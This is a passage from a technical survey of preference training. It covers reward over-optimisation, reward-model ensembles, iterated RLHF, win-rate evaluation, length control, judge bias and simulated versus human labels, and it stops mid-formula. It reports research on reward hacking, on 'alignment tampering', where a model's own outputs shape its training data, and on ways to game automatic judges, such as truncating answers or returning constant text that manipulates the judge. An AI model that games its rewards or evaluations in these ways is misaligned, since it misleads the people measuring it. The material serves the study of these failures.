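If over-optimisation exploits one reward model's mistakes, a second model with different mistakes could expose them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlpacaFarm's instructions and ensembles of five reward models. The models in each ensemble learned from the same labels and differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the order of the data. AlpacaFarm's own 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the gold model.

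They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

Suppose five models score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all five score another answer 1.2. The 3.0 is probably a mistake, but it raises the first answer's mean to 1.4, so that answer ranks higher by mean score. The second answer ranks higher by lowest score, with 1.2 against 0.9. It also ranks higher if we subtract half the variance from the mean, which was the multiple that worked best for best-of-n. The first answer's variance is 0.64, so its score falls to 1.08, while the second answer's stays at 1.2.

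With best-of-n and clean labels, all three combinations improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent over single reward models with 44 million parameters. With 25 per cent of labels flipped, they improved it by as much as 75 per cent. The mean still over-optimised with flipped labels, but the other two showed no decline up to n = 12,500, the largest n tested. Generating and scoring that many answers for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

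Over-optimisation was harder to stop with PPO. The two cautious combinations reduced it but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. With a single reward model, only a penalty of 0.2 stopped it, and that also limited the policy's gains. The penalty alone could not match the ensemble because it restrains every change, good or bad, whereas the variance term mainly restrains changes that the reward models disagree about.

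Disagreement between reward models reveals only some of their errors, however. Five models trained on the same labels will tend to share any bias in those labels, and when they do, their variance will stay low. The random label flips in this experiment are the kind of error that should vary most between reward models, so the experiment is a favourable test of using disagreement to detect errors.

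### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

Fresh pairs from the current policy can help both DPO and methods that use a reward model. With a reward model, the developer samples and labels new pairs, trains a new reward model on them and optimises the policy again.

Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total is

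R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than a single round achieves at the same distance. Because of the logarithm, going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Repetition also does nothing about the part of the error that α reflects, such as selection on noise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a 410-million-parameter policy and AlpacaFarm's instructions. In each of four rounds, a gold model labelled answer pairs for 1,000 instructions. The researchers varied which labels the new reward model learned from, how they combined it with earlier reward models, and which policy each round started from.

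After the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the SFT model, the score after four rounds stayed positive even at large distances. Gains shrank after the third round for most variants, and some over-optimisation remained in all of them.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because the final reward model was trained on 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 pairs also did far better than the first one, so fresh answers helped even without extra data. Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models was not clearly better than using only the latest one, at least with the smallest reward models.

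It was also best to restart each round from the SFT model. When each round continued from the previous policy, models that had over-optimised early mostly failed to recover, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. Starting between the old and new policies led to steady improvement, but didn't catch up with restarting from the SFT model within four rounds. The formula above assumes that the policy keeps moving outward from where the last round ended. That may work if each round stops before the peak, but a developer without a gold model can't easily tell when that is.

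### Biases that arrive with good answers

When training pairs are sampled from the model itself, its better answers may share some irrelevant or harmful feature, and preference labels will then reward that feature along with the quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) call this "alignment tampering" in their paper of the same name, because the model influences the data it will be trained on. This can happen without any intent on the model's part.

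To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that its better answers to certain prompts also tended to mention the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1 per cent. The figures were 36 and 1.3 per cent when people labelled pairs in the same way. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79 per cent of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself.

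The word appeared in 19 per cent of the model's answers before preference training and in nearly all of them after PPO or DPO. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share to 60 per cent. Best-of-n sampling also made the model promote particular brands and political messages more often when the researchers tied such promotion to quality in the same way.

In the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, true quality falls, and a gold model can detect the fall. Here the win rate *rose* together with the bias, so a curve of win rates would have looked like a success. Better reward models aren't enough to fix this either. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that scored answers without the word higher, other things being equal. Best-of-n sampling still made the word more frequent, because the answers that contained it were better in other respects.

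With repeated rounds of labelling, the bias grew much more slowly by the fifth round, but so did the win rate. After the first rounds, nearly every sampled answer contained the word, so both answers in a new pair usually had it and the labels stopped favouring it. Two of three reward models designed to resist exploitation showed a similar trade-off under PPO, and the third did little to slow the bias.

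The researchers built the link between quality and bias into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training creates links this strong. When bias and quality were unrelated, best-of-n sampling didn't amplify the bias. The bias also grew much less in two ordinary models trained against a reward model that had learned it, from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. But ordinary training could plausibly create weaker links, and when the biased answers were only slightly better, best-of-16 still tripled the bias, from 11 to 33 per cent.

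## Measuring the trained model by win rate

A win rate is only an average of one judge's choices, so it can rise even as an unwanted trait becomes more common in the answers. How informative it is depends on the instructions, the reference model and the judge.

### From single verdicts to a percentage

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose a fixed set of instructions that played no part in training.
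2. Have the trained model and the reference model each write one answer to every instruction.
3. Put the two answers to each instruction in random order.
4. Ask the judge to choose one.
5. Count each win as 1 and each loss as 0, and take the average.

A model that beats the reference model on 443 of AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions has a win rate of 55 per cent. Dubois and colleagues chose Davinci003 as the reference partly because it performed about as well as the models they were training. A much weaker reference would have pushed every win rate towards 100 per cent, making differences between models hard to see.

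The judge is AlpacaFarm's simulated pool without the random flips, which would halve every gap between models.

If the instructions are a random sample of the requests that matter, the standard error of a win rate W over N instructions is √(W(1 − W)/N). For W = 0.5 and N = 805, this is √(0.25/805), or about 1.8 percentage points. A measured win rate of 50 per cent then has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46.5 to 53.5 per cent.

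The difference between two models' win rates includes the sampling error of both. If their results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points, and a gap would have to be at least about five points to stand out from chance. But both models answer the same instructions and are compared with the same reference answers, which usually makes the comparison more precise. The standard error is then about √(D/N), where N is the number of instructions and D is the share of them on which the two models get different verdicts. If D is 30 per cent, the standard error is 1.9 points and a gap of 3.8 points is enough.

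By this standard, AlpacaFarm's simulated evaluation can distinguish PPO from the SFT model, which scored ten points lower, but not from best-of-1,024, which scored 1.8 points lower. Without paired results, detecting a two-point gap would take about 4,800 instructions. Human judgements on that many would cost about $1,440 per model at AlpacaFarm's prices.

The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs. When Zhu and colleagues repeated runs of the same method on AlpacaFarm's data, the results had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.8 points.

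### The 805 instructions

Dubois and colleagues combined five public test sets. The last column of the table gives the standard error for a model that wins half of its comparisons.

| Source | Instructions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 3.1 points |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 3.6 points |
| Koala | 156 | 4.0 points |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 129 | 4.4 points |
| Vicuna | 80 | 5.6 points |
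| All five | 805 | 1.8 points |

The instructions include "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression", a request for help with handwriting, and a request to turn a Martin Luther King speech into a rap song. Most are simple, and each is a single request with no further conversation. Results for a single source are too imprecise to show that a model is good at, say, Vicuna's questions and bad at Koala's.

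The researchers wanted the mixture to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, Stanford's earlier model. They couldn't publish those requests under the demo's terms of use, so they used them as a private check. They picked 200, leaving out unsafe requests, questions about the chatbot itself and anything with personal information. They had the simulated pool judge 11 systems on both the mixture and these 200 requests. The two sets of win rates had an r² of 0.97, so a straight-line fit based on one set accounts for 97 per cent of the variation in the other.

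This correlation is good evidence that the public instructions can stand in for the demo's. It isn't evidence that the judge is right, because the same judge produced both sets of win rates. The systems' win rates ranged from 11 per cent for the pretrained LLaMA 7B to 79 per cent for GPT-4. With a spread that wide, an r² of 0.97 still allows a typical error of about three points, which is small next to the gap between LLaMA and GPT-4 but larger than many gaps between training methods. The check also isn't fully independent, because the demo requests had guided the choice of test sets.

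### Answers that keep growing

Preference training makes answers longer. The table shows average lengths in characters on the test instructions.

| Method | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 278 | 278 |
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
| Best-of-16 | 565 | 570 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| Expert iteration, n = 128 | 525 | 528 |

The best-of-n rows are the most informative because this method doesn't change the model's weights. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 128 makes the selected answers about 200 characters longer, purely because the reward model scores longer answers higher among those the SFT model already generates.

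The text of the AlpacaFarm paper gives PPO's average output length as "637 tokens", but the paper's tables show that the unit is characters. The models could write at most 300 tokens.

Among models that answer the question, both human and simulated judges lean towards the longer answer. Length alone isn't enough, since the pretrained LLaMA 7B wrote the longest answers, at 950 characters, and had the lowest win rate. The extra text in a longer answer may also be wrong. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, the SFT model answered "Who made Berlin?" with a single sentence crediting the German people. The PPO model trained on simulated labels wrote a long history that included settlers from 2300 BC and a Roman town named "Berlinium", neither of which existed. The PPO model trained on human labels wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor.

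Length can also distort comparisons with other systems. Crowdworkers gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO model a win rate of 55 per cent and ChatGPT 53 per cent, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and its answers averaged only 333. In a later evaluation without that limit, and with a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT's win rate was 89 per cent and the PPO model's was 44 per cent.

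### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, the later evaluation, is a public leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm and uses the same 805 instructions. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference answers and judges each comparison, giving a probability instead of a single vote. AlpacaFarm had left the judge's preference for longer answers uncorrected because people share it. On a leaderboard, however, developers could exploit that preference much further than human judges would probably have allowed.

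In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much verbosity affects win rate by prompting several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. On the raw score, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 per cent of comparisons against its own normal answers when prompted to be concise and 64.3 per cent when prompted for detail. This one-line change to the prompt affected the win rate more than most changes to a training method do.

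Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. The probability that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x is

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x).

The first part, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in quality between the two models. In the second part, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. In the last part, γ_x measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much this difficulty matters for the model.

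Scoring sets the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and averages the remaining prediction over all 805 instructions. Suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the predicted win probability is σ(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76) = 0.60. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.2) = 0.45, which puts the model behind the baseline instead of ahead of it.

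The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard and then fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves earlier scores unchanged. The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model gets exactly 50 per cent against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 40 per cent into 60 per cent. Dividing by length would lose these properties.

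The table shows how much prompting for detail still matters after the correction.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

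Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues report that sensitivity to the prompt, measured relative to each model's score, fell from 25 to 10 per cent. In percentage points, the range of scores narrowed a lot for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral but only a little for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and it widened slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining sensitivity may be legitimate, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

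The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the gain could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Arena's visitors are also swayed by surface features.

One entry that combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling averaged 2,616 characters per answer, and its win rate fell from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent. Open models with preference training generally lost the most, which fits the suspicion that part of their apparent progress came from longer answers.

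### What length control leaves in place

The regression doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of useful content. If a model's longer answers are better because they include a needed example, the length term may capture some of that improvement, and the correction will remove it.

A developer can also exploit the length correction by cutting nearly all of a model's answers down to a few characters and sparing only the excellent ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The short answers lose and the spared ones win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 per cent and the corrected rate was 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large length effects lowered the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw rate.

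Other biases stay in the score unless someone adds a term for each. For example, judges favour answers with lists and tend to favour their own answers. As the judge, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had given it 32.7 per cent. Much of that difference was general leniency, since Mistral Large also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate from 19.3 to 28.9 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the five models in this test in the same order.

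In 2024, researchers demonstrated a more basic failure when they reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent with a "model" that returned the same irrelevant text for every instruction. No correction for length or style addresses this, because the text manipulated the judge. A person who read three of the answers would have noticed at once. A high automatic score is therefore worth little until someone has looked at the answers behind it.

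### Preference leakage

That result took deliberate effort, but a judge can also favour a model without anyone intending it, if the model learned from data written by the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with three models, each as both teacher and judge: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
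2. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model on each teacher's answers. They did this with Mistral 7B and again with Qwen 2.5 14B.
3. They compared these students in pairs on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and the harder Arena-Hard, with the teachers as judges.

A student's *preference leakage score* is how far its win rate with its own teacher as judge lies above its average win rate with the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. The score for a pair is the mean of the two students' scores. If each student wins 60 per cent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40 per cent when the other does, the score is 20 per cent. When the students are evenly matched, as here, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the win rates that the two judges give a student.

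| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage scores above 20 per cent are large enough to reverse most comparisons between training methods. But all the large scores involve Gemini, and there was hardly any leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. Teachers with similar preferences presumably pass on similar habits, so neither rewards those habits more than the other does.

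The effect shrinks as the judge and the teacher become less closely related. In the comparison between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it averaged 23.6 per cent when the teachers themselves judged, 8.9 per cent when close relatives such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged, and 2.8 per cent when older members of the two families did.

The training method mattered just as much. Li and colleagues also ran a version close to simulated preference training. They fine-tuned the student on human-written answers, had it write two answers to each prompt, let the teacher choose the better one and trained with DPO. Leakage fell from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent. It makes sense that a student picks up fewer mannerisms from a teacher's choices than from its prose. The 5.2 is the average of 7.7 on Arena-Hard and 2.7 on AlpacaEval 2, and the 2.7 is about as large as the expected sampling error with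 805 prompts, so leakage through preference labels alone is less certain and probably modest. However, many recipes use the same strong model to write example answers and to label preferences, and they would get the larger effect too.

Recognition doesn't seem to explain why judges favour their own students. When asked to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as chance. Yet a small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82 per cent of the time, so the answers do contain traces of the teacher. To find out what these traces were, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers. Neutralising their style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and changing their format or wording reduced it nearly as much. Rewriting also makes all the answers sound more like the model that rewrote them, which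 could explain why the three changes had similar effects.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a judge on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4's mistakes favoured that model by 17.8 percentage points. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

### When the same model labels and judges

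AlpacaFarm's evaluation is circular by design, because the same pool of simulated annotators labels the training pairs and judges the trained model. This is defensible for comparing training methods, since a higher win rate shows that a method is better at fitting a model to the pool's preferences. But the win rate should not be read as a forecast of human judgments. The PPO model trained on simulated labels had a win rate ten points higher than the SFT model's under the simulated judge, but one point lower under human judges.

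Using a judge from another model family breaks the most direct link. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on pairs ranked by a separate reward model in *RainbowPO*, a study of which changes to DPO help. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B judge the results on AlpacaEval 2. According to the figures they cite, the two judges agree with people about equally often, 68.5 and 67.5 per cent of the time.

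The judges nevertheless gave very different scores. The final model's length-controlled win rate was 51.7 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and 63.9 per cent with Llama 3 70B. A bias towards a judge's own answers or those of related models would produce a gap in this direction, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote the reference answers and Llama 3 70B is a larger relative of the trained model. Across seven training methods, Llama's scores were between 13 and 26 points higher, but the two judges' rankings differed only in the order of three neighbouring pairs. So the choice of judge can change a win rate greatly while the ranking of clearly different methods stays the same.

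Judges can disagree about whether a small change improves a model, and an evaluation with only one judge would not reveal this. Zhao and colleagues added six changes to DPO one at a time, and the two judges disagreed on whether four of them raised or lowered the length-controlled win rate. For example, changing the reference policy lowered the win rate by 1.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and raised it by 2.9 with Llama. The reported standard error for GPT-4 Turbo's scores is about 0.8 points, so some of these disagreements are probably noise.

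Gold reward scores provide a second check. They make the evaluation less circular if the gold model was trained on human labels and wasn't used to train the model being evaluated, although the gold model can still share a bias with the judge.

Only human judgements can show what people prefer. Having people compare a trained model directly with its SFT model on 200 instructions would cost just about $60 at AlpacaFarm's rates. The standard error would be 3.5 points, which is too large to rank similar methods but small enough to reveal when people don't share a judge's strong preference.

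### Evaluations in 2026

Preference-training papers from 2026 tend to combine several measures. The tests of PORT and PLC-DPO each used a reward model and an LLM judge, and Zhu and colleagues added a safety classifier for harmful requests. The PLC-DPO tests still included AlpacaEval 2, while Amazon's researchers used Arena-Hard v2 for Rufus-Air. Three papers are too few to describe the whole field, but they show that "win rate" no longer refers to one standard procedure.

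The win rate can depend on how the judge's verdicts are counted. Zhu and colleagues have GPT-4 judge every pair in both orders and count only the verdicts that stay the same. Suppose a model wins 40 per cent of pairs in both orders, loses 30 per cent in both, and gets inconsistent verdicts on the rest. Their method gives a win rate of 40/70, or 57 per cent, whereas counting each inconsistent pair as half a win would give 55 per cent. Leaving out the inconsistent pairs removes noise from position bias, but it also makes the models look further apart.

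Sample sizes also vary. In their experiments on Anthropic's HH data, the same researchers tested each model on 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of about five points even before they drop any pairs. PORT's 1.8-point lead over the filtering method SamS on that dataset is therefore far too small to show that PORT is better.

AlpacaEval 2 was already showing problems in 2024. Zhao and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 22.9 to 51.7 per cent, which nominally puts a small open model ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. More likely, preference training had fitted the model to the kind of answer the judge rates highly. By 2026, the strongest models were far ahead of the benchmark's reference model, from November 2023, so the official comparison probably separates them poorly.

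Under the Bradley–Terry model, a model whose reward is 5 above the reference's has an expected win rate of 99.3 per cent, and one whose reward is 6 above has an expected win rate of 99.8 per cent. On 805 instructions, that is about five losses against two, a difference that could easily be chance. If the two models faced each other directly, the better one would win 73 per cent of the time. The same 805 instructions can therefore remain useful with a stronger reference, provided the judge can still identify the better of two very good answers. For small models trained with different methods, the usual reference is the SFT model or a DPO baseline, which keeps win rates in the range where 805 instructions can separate the models.

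## What carries over from simulation to human feedback

AlpacaFarm predicted fairly well which training methods would do best with human labels. But people liked the model trained on its simulated labels no better than the starting model. Both results come from small experiments. Later work has mostly mixed a few human labels with many simulated ones, and has usually used a language model as the final judge.

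### The same methods, trained and judged twice

Dubois and colleagues compared two pipelines. In one, a noisy pool of simulated annotators labelled the training pairs, and the same pool without added noise judged the finished models. In the other, crowdworkers did both jobs. Both pipelines used the same starting model, instructions and reference model (Davinci003). For the human runs, the researchers searched only the range of settings that had worked in simulation.

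The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors of up to 1.8 points. Asterisks mark models that the researchers did not train, so the two columns for these models differ only in who judged the outputs.

| Model | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4* | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | not run |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
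| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | not run |
| Reward conditioning | 32.4 | not run |
| Davinci001* | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B* | 11.3 | 6.5 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.98. Dubois and colleagues conclude that researchers can develop methods in the simulator and apply what they learn to human data.

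### What the correlation rests on

Ten models in the table have both scores. Four of them are the ones with asterisks, which range from a raw pretrained model to GPT-4, and almost any judge would put those in roughly the right order. Without them the correlation is 0.94. For k models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With six models and one swapped pair of neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94.

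Two of those six are SFT models, which use no preference labels, so only the judge differs for them too. The other four methods went through both pipelines: PPO, best-of-1,024, expert iteration and binary FeedME. They finished in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is decent evidence, but much weaker than a correlation of 0.98 suggests. The order of the top two may also be partly luck. PPO led best-of-1,024 by only 1.8 points in simulation, and if that is the true gap, a new set of test instructions would reverse their order about one time in four.

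Dubois and colleagues left Quark and reward conditioning out of the test with human feedback because both had done badly during development. This saved money, but researchers use a simulator largely to discard methods, and the test can't show whether a discarded method would have done well with human labels.

The human and simulated rankings disagree in two places. People preferred the SFT model trained on 10,000 examples to the one trained on 52,000, while the simulated judge ranked them the other way around. People also put PPO slightly above ChatGPT, while the simulated judge put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues don't regard either reversal as a serious mistake, since they would not expect more examples to hurt performance or a 7-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT by much. But the second reversal fits a known bias. Nine of the 13 simulated annotators run on GPT-4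 or ChatGPT, and the simulated judge scored those two models about nine points higher than people did.

Even where the order carried over, the size of the gains often did not.

| Method | Gain over the starting model, simulated | Gain, human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1,024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

In simulation, expert iteration looked worthwhile and binary FeedME looked harmless. With human labels, the gain from expert iteration was too small to distinguish from zero, and binary FeedME made the model worse. Measurement error could explain part of this difference. If the crowdworkers happened to rate the starting model two or three points too high, that would account for part of the FeedME loss and most of the reversal between the two SFT models.

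All the trained models started from LLaMA 7B, and the test instructions were all single requests, most of them simple. Rankings of training methods can change with the task even when the source of the labels stays the same. DPO matched PPO here in simulation, but it solved no problems in the competitive programming tests described earlier. The simulated annotators were also far stronger than the model they judged, and Dubois and colleagues suggest studying what happens when the same model is both annotator and trainee.

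Repeating the test on a newer base model would not be expensive. At AlpacaFarm's rates, 10,000 human labels and human judgements of ten models would cost about $5,400.

### Simulated labels, human judges

The comparison of rankings never asks people to judge a model trained on simulated labels. Dubois and colleagues did this in a separate experiment.

| Model | Human-judged win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
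| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT starting model | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

The noisy pool gave the worst model, even though it best reproduced the behaviour of human labels during training. The single GPT-4 prompt produced a little over half of the improvement that human labels did, although it had misled the researchers about how long training could continue. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance.

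A label from the noisy pool matches the human majority 57.5 per cent of the time, which is 7.5 points better than guessing. A GPT-4 label is 15 points better than guessing, and a crowdworker's is 16. The value of weakly informative labels grows with the square of this margin. By this rough calculation, 10,000 labels from the noisy pool are worth about 2,200 crowdworker labels for learning what the crowd prefers, and 10,000 GPT-4 labels are worth about 8,800.

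By that count, a model trained on GPT-4's labels should have been almost as good as one trained on human labels, but it scored five points lower. One likely reason is that GPT-4's errors follow patterns, which the reward model learns as preferences. The model trained on human labels may also have had an advantage in selection, because people had judged several of its checkpoints. The gap is also only about two standard errors.

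Differences between simulated and human preferences matter less when the labels are used to rank methods, because the simulated judge shares the preferences of the pool that produced the labels. A method's rank depended on how well it learned a preference from 10,000 inconsistent labels and how soon it began to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training on human labels involves much the same difficulties.

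The experiment doesn't prove that the noise added by flipping labels made the model worse. The two simulated set-ups also differ in the number of annotators and in the length of training, since the researchers stopped one run after 40 PPO steps and the other after 30. Training a PPO model on the pool's labels without flips would separate these causes, and would cost about $120 for labels and $242 for human judgements.

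### Model labels against human labels in newer work

Replacing human labels with model labels does much more harm on some tasks than on others. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on two datasets, HH-RLHF (dialogue) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels and with two mixtures of both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the trained models against the SFT model.

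| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with some pairs chosen at random for human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of pairs selected for human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

GPT-4o's labels were almost as useful as human ones for summaries, but a dialogue model trained on them was no better than its starting point. GPT-4o's accuracy on the two datasets differed by only four points, at 78.8 per cent on TL;DR (summaries) and 74.7 per cent on HH-RLHF (dialogue), so a modest difference in agreement is a poor guide to how useful the labels will be.

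Smaller models can fail to predict human preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif had five open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters label preference pairs from three datasets. On HH-RLHF, none did meaningfully better than guessing, and the largest, Qwen 3 14B, matched the human label only 47 per cent of the time. It matched 71 per cent of the labels on UltraFeedback, but those labels come from GPT-4, so the higher figure mainly shows that one language model can predict another's labels.

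Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at PRISM, a dataset that records the backgrounds of annotators from many populations. They compared a model's average internal activations for preferred and rejected answers. These averages clearly differed in the pretrained model. After fine-tuning and preference training, the difference shrank or disappeared, whereas on standard preference datasets it usually grew. The researchers conclude that aligned models may be poor annotators for people whose tastes differ from those in the usual training data. This is suggestive, but a difference in average activations is only indirect evidence about the labels a model would give.

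### Sending selected pairs to people

The third row of the table above comes from RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), which uses human annotators only for the pairs that GPT-4o has probably labelled wrongly.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels. The program then calculates, for each pair, how much higher the preferred answer scores than the rejected one, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
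3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the others, so the program trusts it. People check a tiny sample of these pairs (less than 0.1 per cent of the data) to make sure that GPT-4o has broadly understood the task.
4. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the pattern. The program reverses the most extreme of these labels without asking anyone.
5. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
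6. A new reward model trains on the trusted pairs and on several copies of each human-labelled pair. The program leaves out many of the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked.

The cycle repeats several times on a quarter of the data, and the final reward model then relabels the whole dataset. People labelled 6 per cent of all pairs in HH-RLHF and 7 per cent in TL;DR. Accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent on HH-RLHF and 88.0 per cent on TL;DR. Training one more reward model on the relabelled data raised accuracy to 91.8 and 89.6 per cent.

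The copying and leaving out were essential. In a smaller test on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 75.0 per cent to 87.7 after five rounds of the full method. It ended at 75.7 without any human labels. It ended at 75.8 with human labels but neither copying nor leaving out, even though people had labelled about a fifth of the pairs in the subset. Xu and colleagues explain that the remaining wrong labels outweighed the corrected ones.

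RLTHF's models also beat those trained entirely on human labels. The researchers attribute this to cleaner data, since human labels contain errors that the reward model smooths out. That is plausible, but their leads are only about two points, and a language model judged the comparisons.

Disagreement between annotators is a stronger reason to doubt that 6 per cent would be enough in practice. Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement rate of about 63 per cent between annotators on HH-RLHF. At that rate, no model can match one person's labels on more than about 76 per cent of pairs, because the rest of the variation is unpredictable. An accuracy of 91.8 per cent is far above this limit, so the labels that RLTHF treated as human must have been much more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' choices. A small sample is more informative when its labels are consistent.

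Like the SelectiveRM filter, the selection misses any bias that is present throughout the dataset. The affected pairs have large positive gaps, so people see almost none of them.

### Correcting the loss with a random sample

A random sample of human labels covers both the pairs on which the model is confidently wrong and those on which it is uncertain. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents debiased DPO (DDPO), a method that uses such a sample to estimate how much simulated labels distort the training loss and then subtracts the distortion.

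1. A model labels N pairs, and the program calculates the average DPO loss on them.
2. People label a smaller set of n pairs, and the model labels these too.
3. For each of the n pairs, the program calculates the loss twice, once with the model's label and once with the human one, and takes the difference.
4. It multiplies each difference by a weight wᵢ, which corrects for any difference between the answers in the two sets.
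5. It subtracts the average weighted difference from the loss in step 1 and trains the policy on the result.

In symbols, with ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair,

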